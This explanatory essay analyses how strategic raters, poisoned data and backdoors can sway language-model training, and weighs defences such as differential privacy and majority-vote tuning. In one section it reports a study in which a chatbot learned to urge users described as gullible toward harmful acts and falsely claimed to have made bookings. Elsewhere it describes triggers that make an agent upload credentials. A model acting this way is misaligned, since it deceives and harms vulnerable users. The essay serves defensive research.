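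Peer prediction reduces a strategic rater's earnings when they lie. In the example, someone who likes an answer but claims to dislike it earns 0.09 less. Low earnings won't identify a strategic rater, though, because honest people with unusual tastes may also predict their peers badly.

### Hidden behaviour without an attacker

Ordinary feedback can also produce behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users described personal problems such as a temptation to return to drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot could also see a short history of each user, which portrayed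 that 2% as gullible and the others as independent.

The chatbot learned to encourage the vulnerable users while giving the others appropriate advice. For example, the researchers sent it the same message, about shouting at colleagues and family, from two versions of one user. It urged the "independent" version to look for the causes of his anger, and told the "gullible" version that his wife should be more submissive. The chatbot scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

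Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that a model learns without an attacker. The description of the user acted as the trigger. It probably also kept the other 98% of users from counteracting the behaviour, because they rated conversations that came with a different description. However, 2% is a much larger share than the poisoned data in the pretraining experiments, and the study involved no real people. The descriptions also made vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise, although further experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, suggested that subtler differences could be enough.

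Adding general safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when that data made up most of the training set, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a separate booking task, where the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that it had made a reservation, this filter led it to talk users out of booking instead.

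The simulated users weren't strategic, since they rewarded answers they liked. A strategic rater might get a different result from the same kind of training. If the chatbot can recognise the rater, it may learn to be blunt with that rater and similar people while staying gentle with everyone else. That would satisfy a rater who only wants blunt answers for themselves, but not one who wants to change the model for all its users. Paid annotators are less likely to have this problem, because the model usually has no information about who is judging it.

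Developers are more likely to find this behaviour than a secret trigger, because the conditions that produce it occur in real conversations. They could run the same tests with different user histories and compare the results. In the experiments, an AI judge could recognise the harmful answers when they were blatant, as in the conversations about personal problems, but often missed subtler manipulation.

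### Correcting a change that people can see

Much of the danger in the backdoor studies depends on concealment. A model that uploaded every user's credentials would do serious damage, but its operator would probably withdraw it as soon as somebody noticed. A model that did this only after a trigger could stay in use for months. A backdoor is easier to deal with once the operator knows what to look for, as with the corrective training against the switch to German, but Reese and colleagues caution that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed.

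A backdoor is easy to plant and hard to detect because its trigger is rare. A strategic rater who wants to change everyday answers has neither advantage, but one who targets a niche subject has some of both. If only a dozen people a year ask about a small firm, a biased answer about it may last a long time, even though anyone who asks can see it.

Visible changes are easier to reverse, but deciding whether to reverse them can be harder. A model clearly shouldn't write gibberish after a secret tag, but if it becomes blunter after training on user ratings, that might be what most people wanted. To correct the effect of dishonest ratings, an operator needs some idea of what honest ones would have been.

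An operator could estimate how much raters exaggerate when their ratings count, without identifying any individual liar. Suppose the operator tells a random half of a group of raters that their ratings will train the next model, tells the other half that theirs won't, and keeps both promises. If the first half picks blunt answers 50% of the time and the second half 45%, the five-point difference is a rough estimate of the exaggeration. Some of it may come from people paying more attention when they think their ratings matter, as the music-player experiment suggests. The operator could still adjust the overall result by up to five points and keep everyone's ratings, including those of the honest minority.

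## Which kind of contributor an influence bound should assume

An operator who can't tell which raters are lying can still limit how much any one of them changes the model. A strict limit also reduces the influence of honest raters and can make the model worse, so how strict it should be depends on what kind of raters the operator expects.

A cautious operator assumes the worst attacker, who may submit anything and want anything. A limit that holds against this attacker also holds against every other contributor, so the operator doesn't have to guess at motives. The backdoor experiments strengthen the case for this assumption, because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which developers had assumed would take a fixed share of the data.

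The operator could instead assume that contributors lie only when they benefit from it. This is probably true of far more people than want to sabotage the AI, and a limit that only has to remove the benefit of lying can leave honest data with more influence. But a single person who wants to do damage for its own sake can defeat such a limit.

A mixed assumption is that a few contributors may do anything while the rest follow their interests. It is the most realistic of these assumptions, but the operator has to estimate the number of saboteurs, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

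Researchers also disagree about which kind of contributor to assume. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep incentives separate from attacks, and so do Aryal and colleagues, whose system accounts for a user's bias when it interprets their data. In Aryal and colleagues' simplest case, the best model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the user always wants it to be higher by b. They prove that the user's report can affect the outcome only if b is less than 1/4. With a larger bias, the system does best to ignore the report. Accounting for bias can therefore limit a user's influence without a formal bound, but the system loses the information in the reports it ignores.

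An and Du discuss strategic feedback and poisoning together and list both among their open problems. They ask whether researchers could test learned voting rules against realistic groups of manipulators, with limited numbers, information and rationality, instead of arbitrary changes to the data. Such a test would use something close to the mixed assumption.

### Guarding against any contributor

Differential privacy is the main way to guarantee a limit on influence that holds for every possible contributor. It was designed to stop people from working out someone's private data from a published result, by ensuring that no one person's data affects the result much. Training has to include some randomness, and it is ε-differentially private if replacing one contributor's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε.

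This also limits what a liar can gain. Suppose a rater values every possible model at between 0 and 1, and honest ratings would give them U on average. Lying can't make any model more than e^ε times as likely, so it can raise their average to at most e^ε × U. The gain is therefore at most

(e^ε − 1) × U ≤ e^ε − 1.

At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.105. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is useless because nobody can gain more than 1. Pai and Roth round the limit to 2ε for ε up to 1.

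The same reasoning applies to how far the rater falls short of a perfect result, 1 − U, which lying can't reduce by more than a factor of e^ε. Combining the two conditions gives a tighter limit,

gain ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

which is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. Even by this calculation, a rater at ε = 1 might gain almost half of everything at stake.

For a group of k people who coordinate their lies, kε replaces ε. The table shows the most each member could gain when ε is 0.1.

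| People acting together | Simple limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 10 | none | 0.46 |
| 50 | none | 0.99 |

So ten colluders are enough to make the simple limit useless. The ε values also add up when a company trains repeatedly on the same people's ratings, so ten rounds at ε = 0.1 give ε = 1. Pai and Roth still count both properties as strengths, because ordinary strategyproof rules generally don't protect against groups and can lose their guarantee when a designer combines them. Differential privacy also needs no payments.

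A given ε protects much better against a backdoor than against a strategic rater. The definition limits how many times likelier a contributor can make an outcome. This restricts rare outcomes much more than common ones, and a strategic rater usually wants something that might well have happened anyway. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring some strange behaviour by accident. At ε = 1, a contributor can't raise that chance above three in a million. But if a model already has a 50% chance of turning out blunt, a contributor could raise that chance to as much as 82%.

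### Protecting records or people

The value of a guarantee also depends on what counts as one contribution. Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters. In ordinary training, each example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the weights move by the average push. Google's method shortens any push longer than a set length, then adds random noise so that no single example has a noticeable effect.

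VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2, plus an extra probability of about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Someone who writes a long document contributes several sequences. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. A text that filled one sequence and appeared seven times would have a combined bound of ε ≤ 14.

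The 250 gibberish documents in the backdoor experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill 410 of these sequences. Their combined ε would be 820, so VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't rule out such an attack, though the noise might still stop it in practice.

To rule it out, a developer would need a much smaller ε. To keep 250 documents from raising the probability of a one-in-a-million accident above about 2%, the developer would have to hold their combined ε to 10 or less, which is 0.04 per document. Limiting the gain from 250 coordinated strategic documents to 0.05 would require an ε of 0.0004 per document.

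Ratings raise the same problem, because a guarantee of ε = 0.01 per rating weakens to ε = 1 for someone who submits 100 ratings and ε = 100 for a contractor who submits 10,000. A developer can avoid this by treating all of a person's ratings as one contribution and limiting their combined influence, though prolific raters then have less influence per rating. This requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, which is difficult when people can open several accounts.

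### When no answer makes much difference

A strict limit on influence makes every report nearly optimal, whether true or false. Economists have proposed several ways to give honesty a small advantage.

Nissim and colleagues propose occasionally switching to a procedure that rewards honesty. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes. It usually chooses the pair with some randomness, favouring pairs that people say they want. Occasionally, it picks a pair entirely at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two they ranked higher, so somebody who lied about their ranking might end up in the programme they like less.

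Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding. In their example, a seller uses buyers' stated valuations to set a price, and everyone who claimed to value the product at more than that price has to buy it, so a buyer who exaggerates may have to overpay. A chatbot company could similarly use each person's ratings both to train the shared model and to set the style of that person's own assistant. Anyone who exaggerated a taste for bluntness would get an assistant too blunt for them. Binding reports wouldn't deter people who mainly want to change the answers others receive.

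When there are only two options, an operator can make honesty exactly optimal. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, study an election in which the organiser adds random noise to the count and declares whoever is ahead the winner. Whatever the noise, a vote for your preferred candidate either helps that candidate win or makes no difference, so you can never do better by voting for the other one, however small your influence is.

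Chen and colleagues also consider people who might lie to hide their opinions. As the organiser adds more noise, a voter's chance of affecting the result falls, but the expected harm from what the result reveals about them falls faster. With enough noise, even people who value their privacy gain more by voting honestly than by lying. Some users may hesitate to give honest ratings to answers about their health or politics, and a limit on influence would reduce their worry about privacy too.

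### What differential privacy costs

Training a language model with differential privacy currently lowers its performance substantially. The table compares the percentage scores of VaultGemma with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
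| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3's design is newer than VaultGemma's, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them.

Private fine-tuning also reduces model quality. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 0.90 at sorting news articles by topic after ordinary fine-tuning, but 0.75 after fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 3 and 0.77 at ε = 8. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its score dropped from 0.80 to 0.46 and 0.48. Relaxing ε from 3 to 8 therefore recovered little of the loss. Yet at ε = 8 the tighter limit on a liar's gain is 0.999, which is far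 too weak to discourage a strategic rater.

Better methods may reduce how much the noise harms the model's performance. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a controller to distribute the noise over the model's layers during training. At ε = 0.5, the strictest setting it tested, this reduced average perplexity from 2.14 to 1.49. The improvement was about half as large at ε = 8, where there is less noise.

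In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how differential privacy affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for the model to know about. The model then wrote articles on those topics, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the original article. The checker found support for 37.7% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure before fine-tuning was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing reliable about these topics.

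Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model has to see a fact several times before it learns it. Under stricter privacy settings, it didn't learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tested. Protecting against the worst attacker unavoidably limits honest contributors too. A bound that stops 20 planted documents from teaching a model a falsehood will also make it hard for 20 honest documents to teach it an obscure truth, or for 20 honest raters to make it respect an unusual need.

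These experiments all protected text. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) points out that user feedback is both especially sensitive and especially valuable for aligning models, because it reflects real use better than web text does. A rating contains much less information than a document, so the trade-offs in protecting ratings could be quite different.

### Using only the majority's choice

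A developer can also limit influence by discarding most of the information in the votes. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes a small random change to a model, compares the new version with the old one, keeps whichever does better, and repeats this for b rounds. If users judge the versions, training uses only the majority's choice from each round.

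For s independent votes per round, m of which an attacker can alter, they give the limit

chance that the final model changes ≤ b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs).

The square root appears because honest votes vary by chance. In a million votes between two equally popular versions, the count for each typically differs from half a million by several hundred. A few altered votes change the winner only if the honest result is extremely close.

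In a single round with a million votes, an attacker would have to alter more than 626 of them before the limit rose above 50%. With 100 million votes, that threshold is 6,266, ten times as many. So this guarantee improves as more people vote, whereas the number of documents needed for the gibberish backdoor stayed about the same as the training data grew. But as a share of all votes, the threshold falls from 0.06% to 0.006%, while a proportional influence bound would keep that share constant.

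Real training takes many rounds. With 150 rounds of a million votes each, the limit passes 50% once the attacker alters four votes in every round. The company would also need 150 million votes in total. The limit is cautious because it covers the case where every round is almost a tie. It also counts any difference in the final model as a success for the attacker, even one the attacker dislikes.

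Labiad and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, using correct answers instead of votes. With 1,200 rounds, it improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 8 improved it about a quarter as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The method works best when it changes only a small number of parameters, so it may be better suited to final adjustments than to most of a model's training.

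It may also discourage misreporting. Each round is a vote between two versions, so a rater who cares only about that round can't gain by voting for the one they like less. A rater who also cares about later rounds might still do so to influence which versions appear in them.

### Guarding against self-interested raters

An operator who assumes self-interest can ignore changes that no rater would want. In the framework of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a rater's utility is an average over prompts. If a change affects a fraction q of the prompts that a rater cares about, and is worth at most V to them on each one, then

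gain ≤ q × V.

The rater may be able to shift the model's behaviour on those prompts only partly, by δ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the value rises in proportion to δ, the limit becomes q × δ × V. The table applies this limit to three changes, with V set to 1. The values of q are assumptions, and the last two values of δ come from the earlier voting examples.

| Change | Share of the rater's prompts affected (q) | Shift in behaviour there (δ) | Most the rater can gain |
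|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a secret tag | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Blunter everyday advice, by exaggerating in 100 of 10,000 votes | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Praise for the rater's own firm, by adding 40 votes to 100 honest ones | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The tag has the strongest effect on the model and is worth the least to an ordinary rater. Everyday advice matters to the rater, but opposing data keeps their influence small. The firm combines high value with little opposition, so it offers by far the largest gain. (That row compares voting with not voting at all. If the owner sincerely prefers the favourable answer, part of the gain comes from honest votes.)

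A limit designed for self-interested raters could therefore allow backdoors, but it would have to restrict each rater's influence on niche subjects. The operator would need a separate limit for each subject, because a complete change in the answers about one small firm would barely affect the model's average behaviour over millions of prompts.

The relevant prompts in this calculation are the ones the contributor cares about, however rare they are in general. Someone who plants a phrase that unlocks harmful answers intends to type it, so their q may be close to 1. A thief who plants a trigger that makes an agent upload credentials may need it to work only once, so V is very large. Self-interested people like these would behave just like the worst attacker, so assuming self-interest justifies a looser bound only if the operator has a fairly good idea of what contributors want.

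### Allowing for both

Computer scientists faced a similar choice when they designed networks of machines with different owners. They call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, whether because of a fault or out of malice. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) argued that designing only for Byzantine participants or only for selfish ones did not work for these networks. Designs for Byzantine participants have to assume a limit on their number, which makes no sense if all participants might cheat when cheating benefits them. Designs for selfish participants can collapse if a single machine malfunctions and acts against its own interest.

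Aiyer and colleagues' model has Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants. Altruistic ones follow the rules even when that leaves them worse off, and rational ones break them only for a net benefit. They built a backup service in which people store copies of one another's files, and designed it to work without altruistic participants, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of its n participants are Byzantine and all the others are rational. With 11 participants, it can tolerate three Byzantine ones.

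"BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services" distinguishes a system in which following the rules exactly is in every rational participant's interest from one that keeps working even when rational participants deviate. A developer could aim for the second kind, a training method that gives acceptable results when people exaggerate their preferences, even if exaggerating still benefits them slightly.

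Several of their assumptions would be hard to meet with raters. A trusted authority has to control who joins, so that nobody can create many false identities. Rational participants are assumed not to collude, and any who do count as Byzantine. The backup service also relies on proof to punish cheats. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it cheated, but a false rating leaves no such proof.

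Game theorists have a definition that does allow for collusion. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) calls an arrangement (k, t)-robust if it withstands up to k rational people who may act together and up to t others with unknown goals. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory for cryptocurrencies, explains that under this definition no group of k people can gain by breaking the rules together, and the t unpredictable people can't affect anyone else's utility.

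This is a demanding standard. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, corresponds to k = 1 and t = 0. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) says that a robust arrangement is not guaranteed to exist for any other combination. For a shared model, protection against even one saboteur would mean that their ratings had no effect on how much anyone else liked the model. A method that learns from everybody can't ensure that, so operators would have to accept a small effect.

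Abraham and colleagues studied when a group can do without a trusted go-between by exchanging messages. Suppose up to k rational members collude and up to t others are saboteurs. If the designer doesn't know what people want, a group of more than 3k + 3t members is enough. If the designer knows what the rational members want and the others can punish deviations, more than 2k + 3t is enough. With ten colluders and five saboteurs, the sufficient group size falls from 46 to 36. These numbers don't carry over to rating systems, where the operator already acts as the go-between. But they show that assuming a mix of rational members and saboteurs can help, because rational members are easier to tolerate than saboteurs when the designer understands their motives.

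Researchers still use this approach for networks of computers that must agree on a shared record, such as a blockchain. *SNARE* (2026) looks for methods that withstand f malicious participants and some larger coalitions of malicious and rational participants. A designer who assumed that everyone was malicious would have no guarantee against those larger coalitions.

Malicious participants can also bribe rational ones to join them. *TRAP* (2021) assumes that malicious participants give everything they gain from an attack to the rational ones who join. If an attack is worth G and needs k recruits, each receives G/k. A small bribe might be enough to recruit a rater, because at ε = 0.1 a rater who lies loses at most 0.05, measured by their own preferences. But each bribed rater adds little to the attack, so the attacker would have to pay many of them.

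### When false data is as powerful as direct access

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that raters can sometimes be as dangerous as the worst attacker, even though they can submit only data. In the paper's setting, each participant trains a personal model on their own data, and a shared model settles at a compromise between the personal ones. A participant with direct access could ignore their data and send the shared model any adjustment at every step. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that if a participant can steer the shared model to a particular target this way, they can also get it as close as they like to that target by inventing a dataset and then following the rules.

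The proof assumes that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, which isn't true of large language models. It also assumes that a participant can invent as much data as they want, so it fits someone who publishes text better than an annotator who picks one of two answers. Finally, it assumes that anyone who supplies enough honest data will get the personal model they want, which a single shared chatbot doesn't offer.

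Their attacker is a strategic participant who wants a particular model, so the same mathematics applies to both a saboteur and a self-interested rater. They expect most data on social media to be strategic, and object to discarding unusual contributions because that can silence minorities. Their proof implies that any robust method becomes more vulnerable as honest participants disagree more, and raters disagree a great deal about style and politics.

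Farhadkhani and colleagues found a simple defence that works without identifying anyone's motive. Many systems penalise the squared distance between the shared model and each personal one, so a participant's influence grows as their personal model becomes more extreme. Penalising the unsquared distance instead caps everyone's influence at the same level, so someone who invents an extreme preference has no more influence than someone who honestly disagrees.

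### One chatbot and three sources of data

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on web text, the judgements of 40 paid raters and thumbs-up votes from the public. How much accuracy the company loses by assuming the worst depends heavily on the number of people. If n people each request a level of bluntness between 0 and 1, one person can move the average by at most 1/n. The company can make the average ε-differentially private by adding suitable random noise with an average size of 1/(n × ε). The table shows the noise needed for ε = 0.1 against one person and against 1,000 accounts acting together.

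| People rating the behaviour | Average noise, against one person | Average noise, against 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | – |
| 100 | 0.1 | – |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

A real model learns many things at once, so protecting it is harder than protecting a single average, but the number of contributors has a similar effect.

For web text, the company has good reason to assume the worst. Anyone can publish anything, including a secret trigger, and no list of authors exists. Assuming self-interest would cover people who promote their own products but miss a saboteur who plants a trigger. A mixed assumption requires a cap on the number of malicious documents, and nobody can enforce one. The company probably won't want to train its whole model with differential privacy and lose years of progress, but it could still assume the worst when it filters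 text, tests the model and plans later training, none of which requires a formal bound.

In the paid pool, protecting against any one person would take noise a quarter as wide as the whole scale, which would ruin the ratings. But the company knows who these people are, chooses what they see and can cap how much each of them does, so it can reasonably assume a mixture that includes one or two saboteurs and perhaps a few friends who collude. Assigning questions at random would keep them from concentrating on a favourite subject, and a fixed limit on each person's influence would stop one prolific annotator from dominating. Most annotators probably care more about their pay than about how the chatbot behaves, so the company should also make sure careful work pays better than guessing.

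The public votes also call for a mixed assumption, but with different numbers. Most voters are sincere or only mildly strategic, while a company or a campaign might control a thousand accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, so limiting each account's influence is not the same as limiting each person's. If 10 million people rate a behaviour, protecting against a thousand false accounts would add noise of 0.001, which would hardly matter. With 100,000 raters, the same protection would add noise of 0.1, and it might work better to count only votes from accounts that are costly to create, such as paid subscriptions.

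Votes about a small firm are the hardest case, because the owner has the most to gain and the company training the chatbot has the least honest data. If 100 people rate those answers, noise of 0.1 would protect against one dishonest person but could also hide a real difference of opinion. A thousand false accounts would overwhelm the honest votes. The company could refuse to train on votes about subjects that so few people rate and rely on published sources instead, but it would then also ignore customers who had correctly reported that the chatbot was wrong about the firm.
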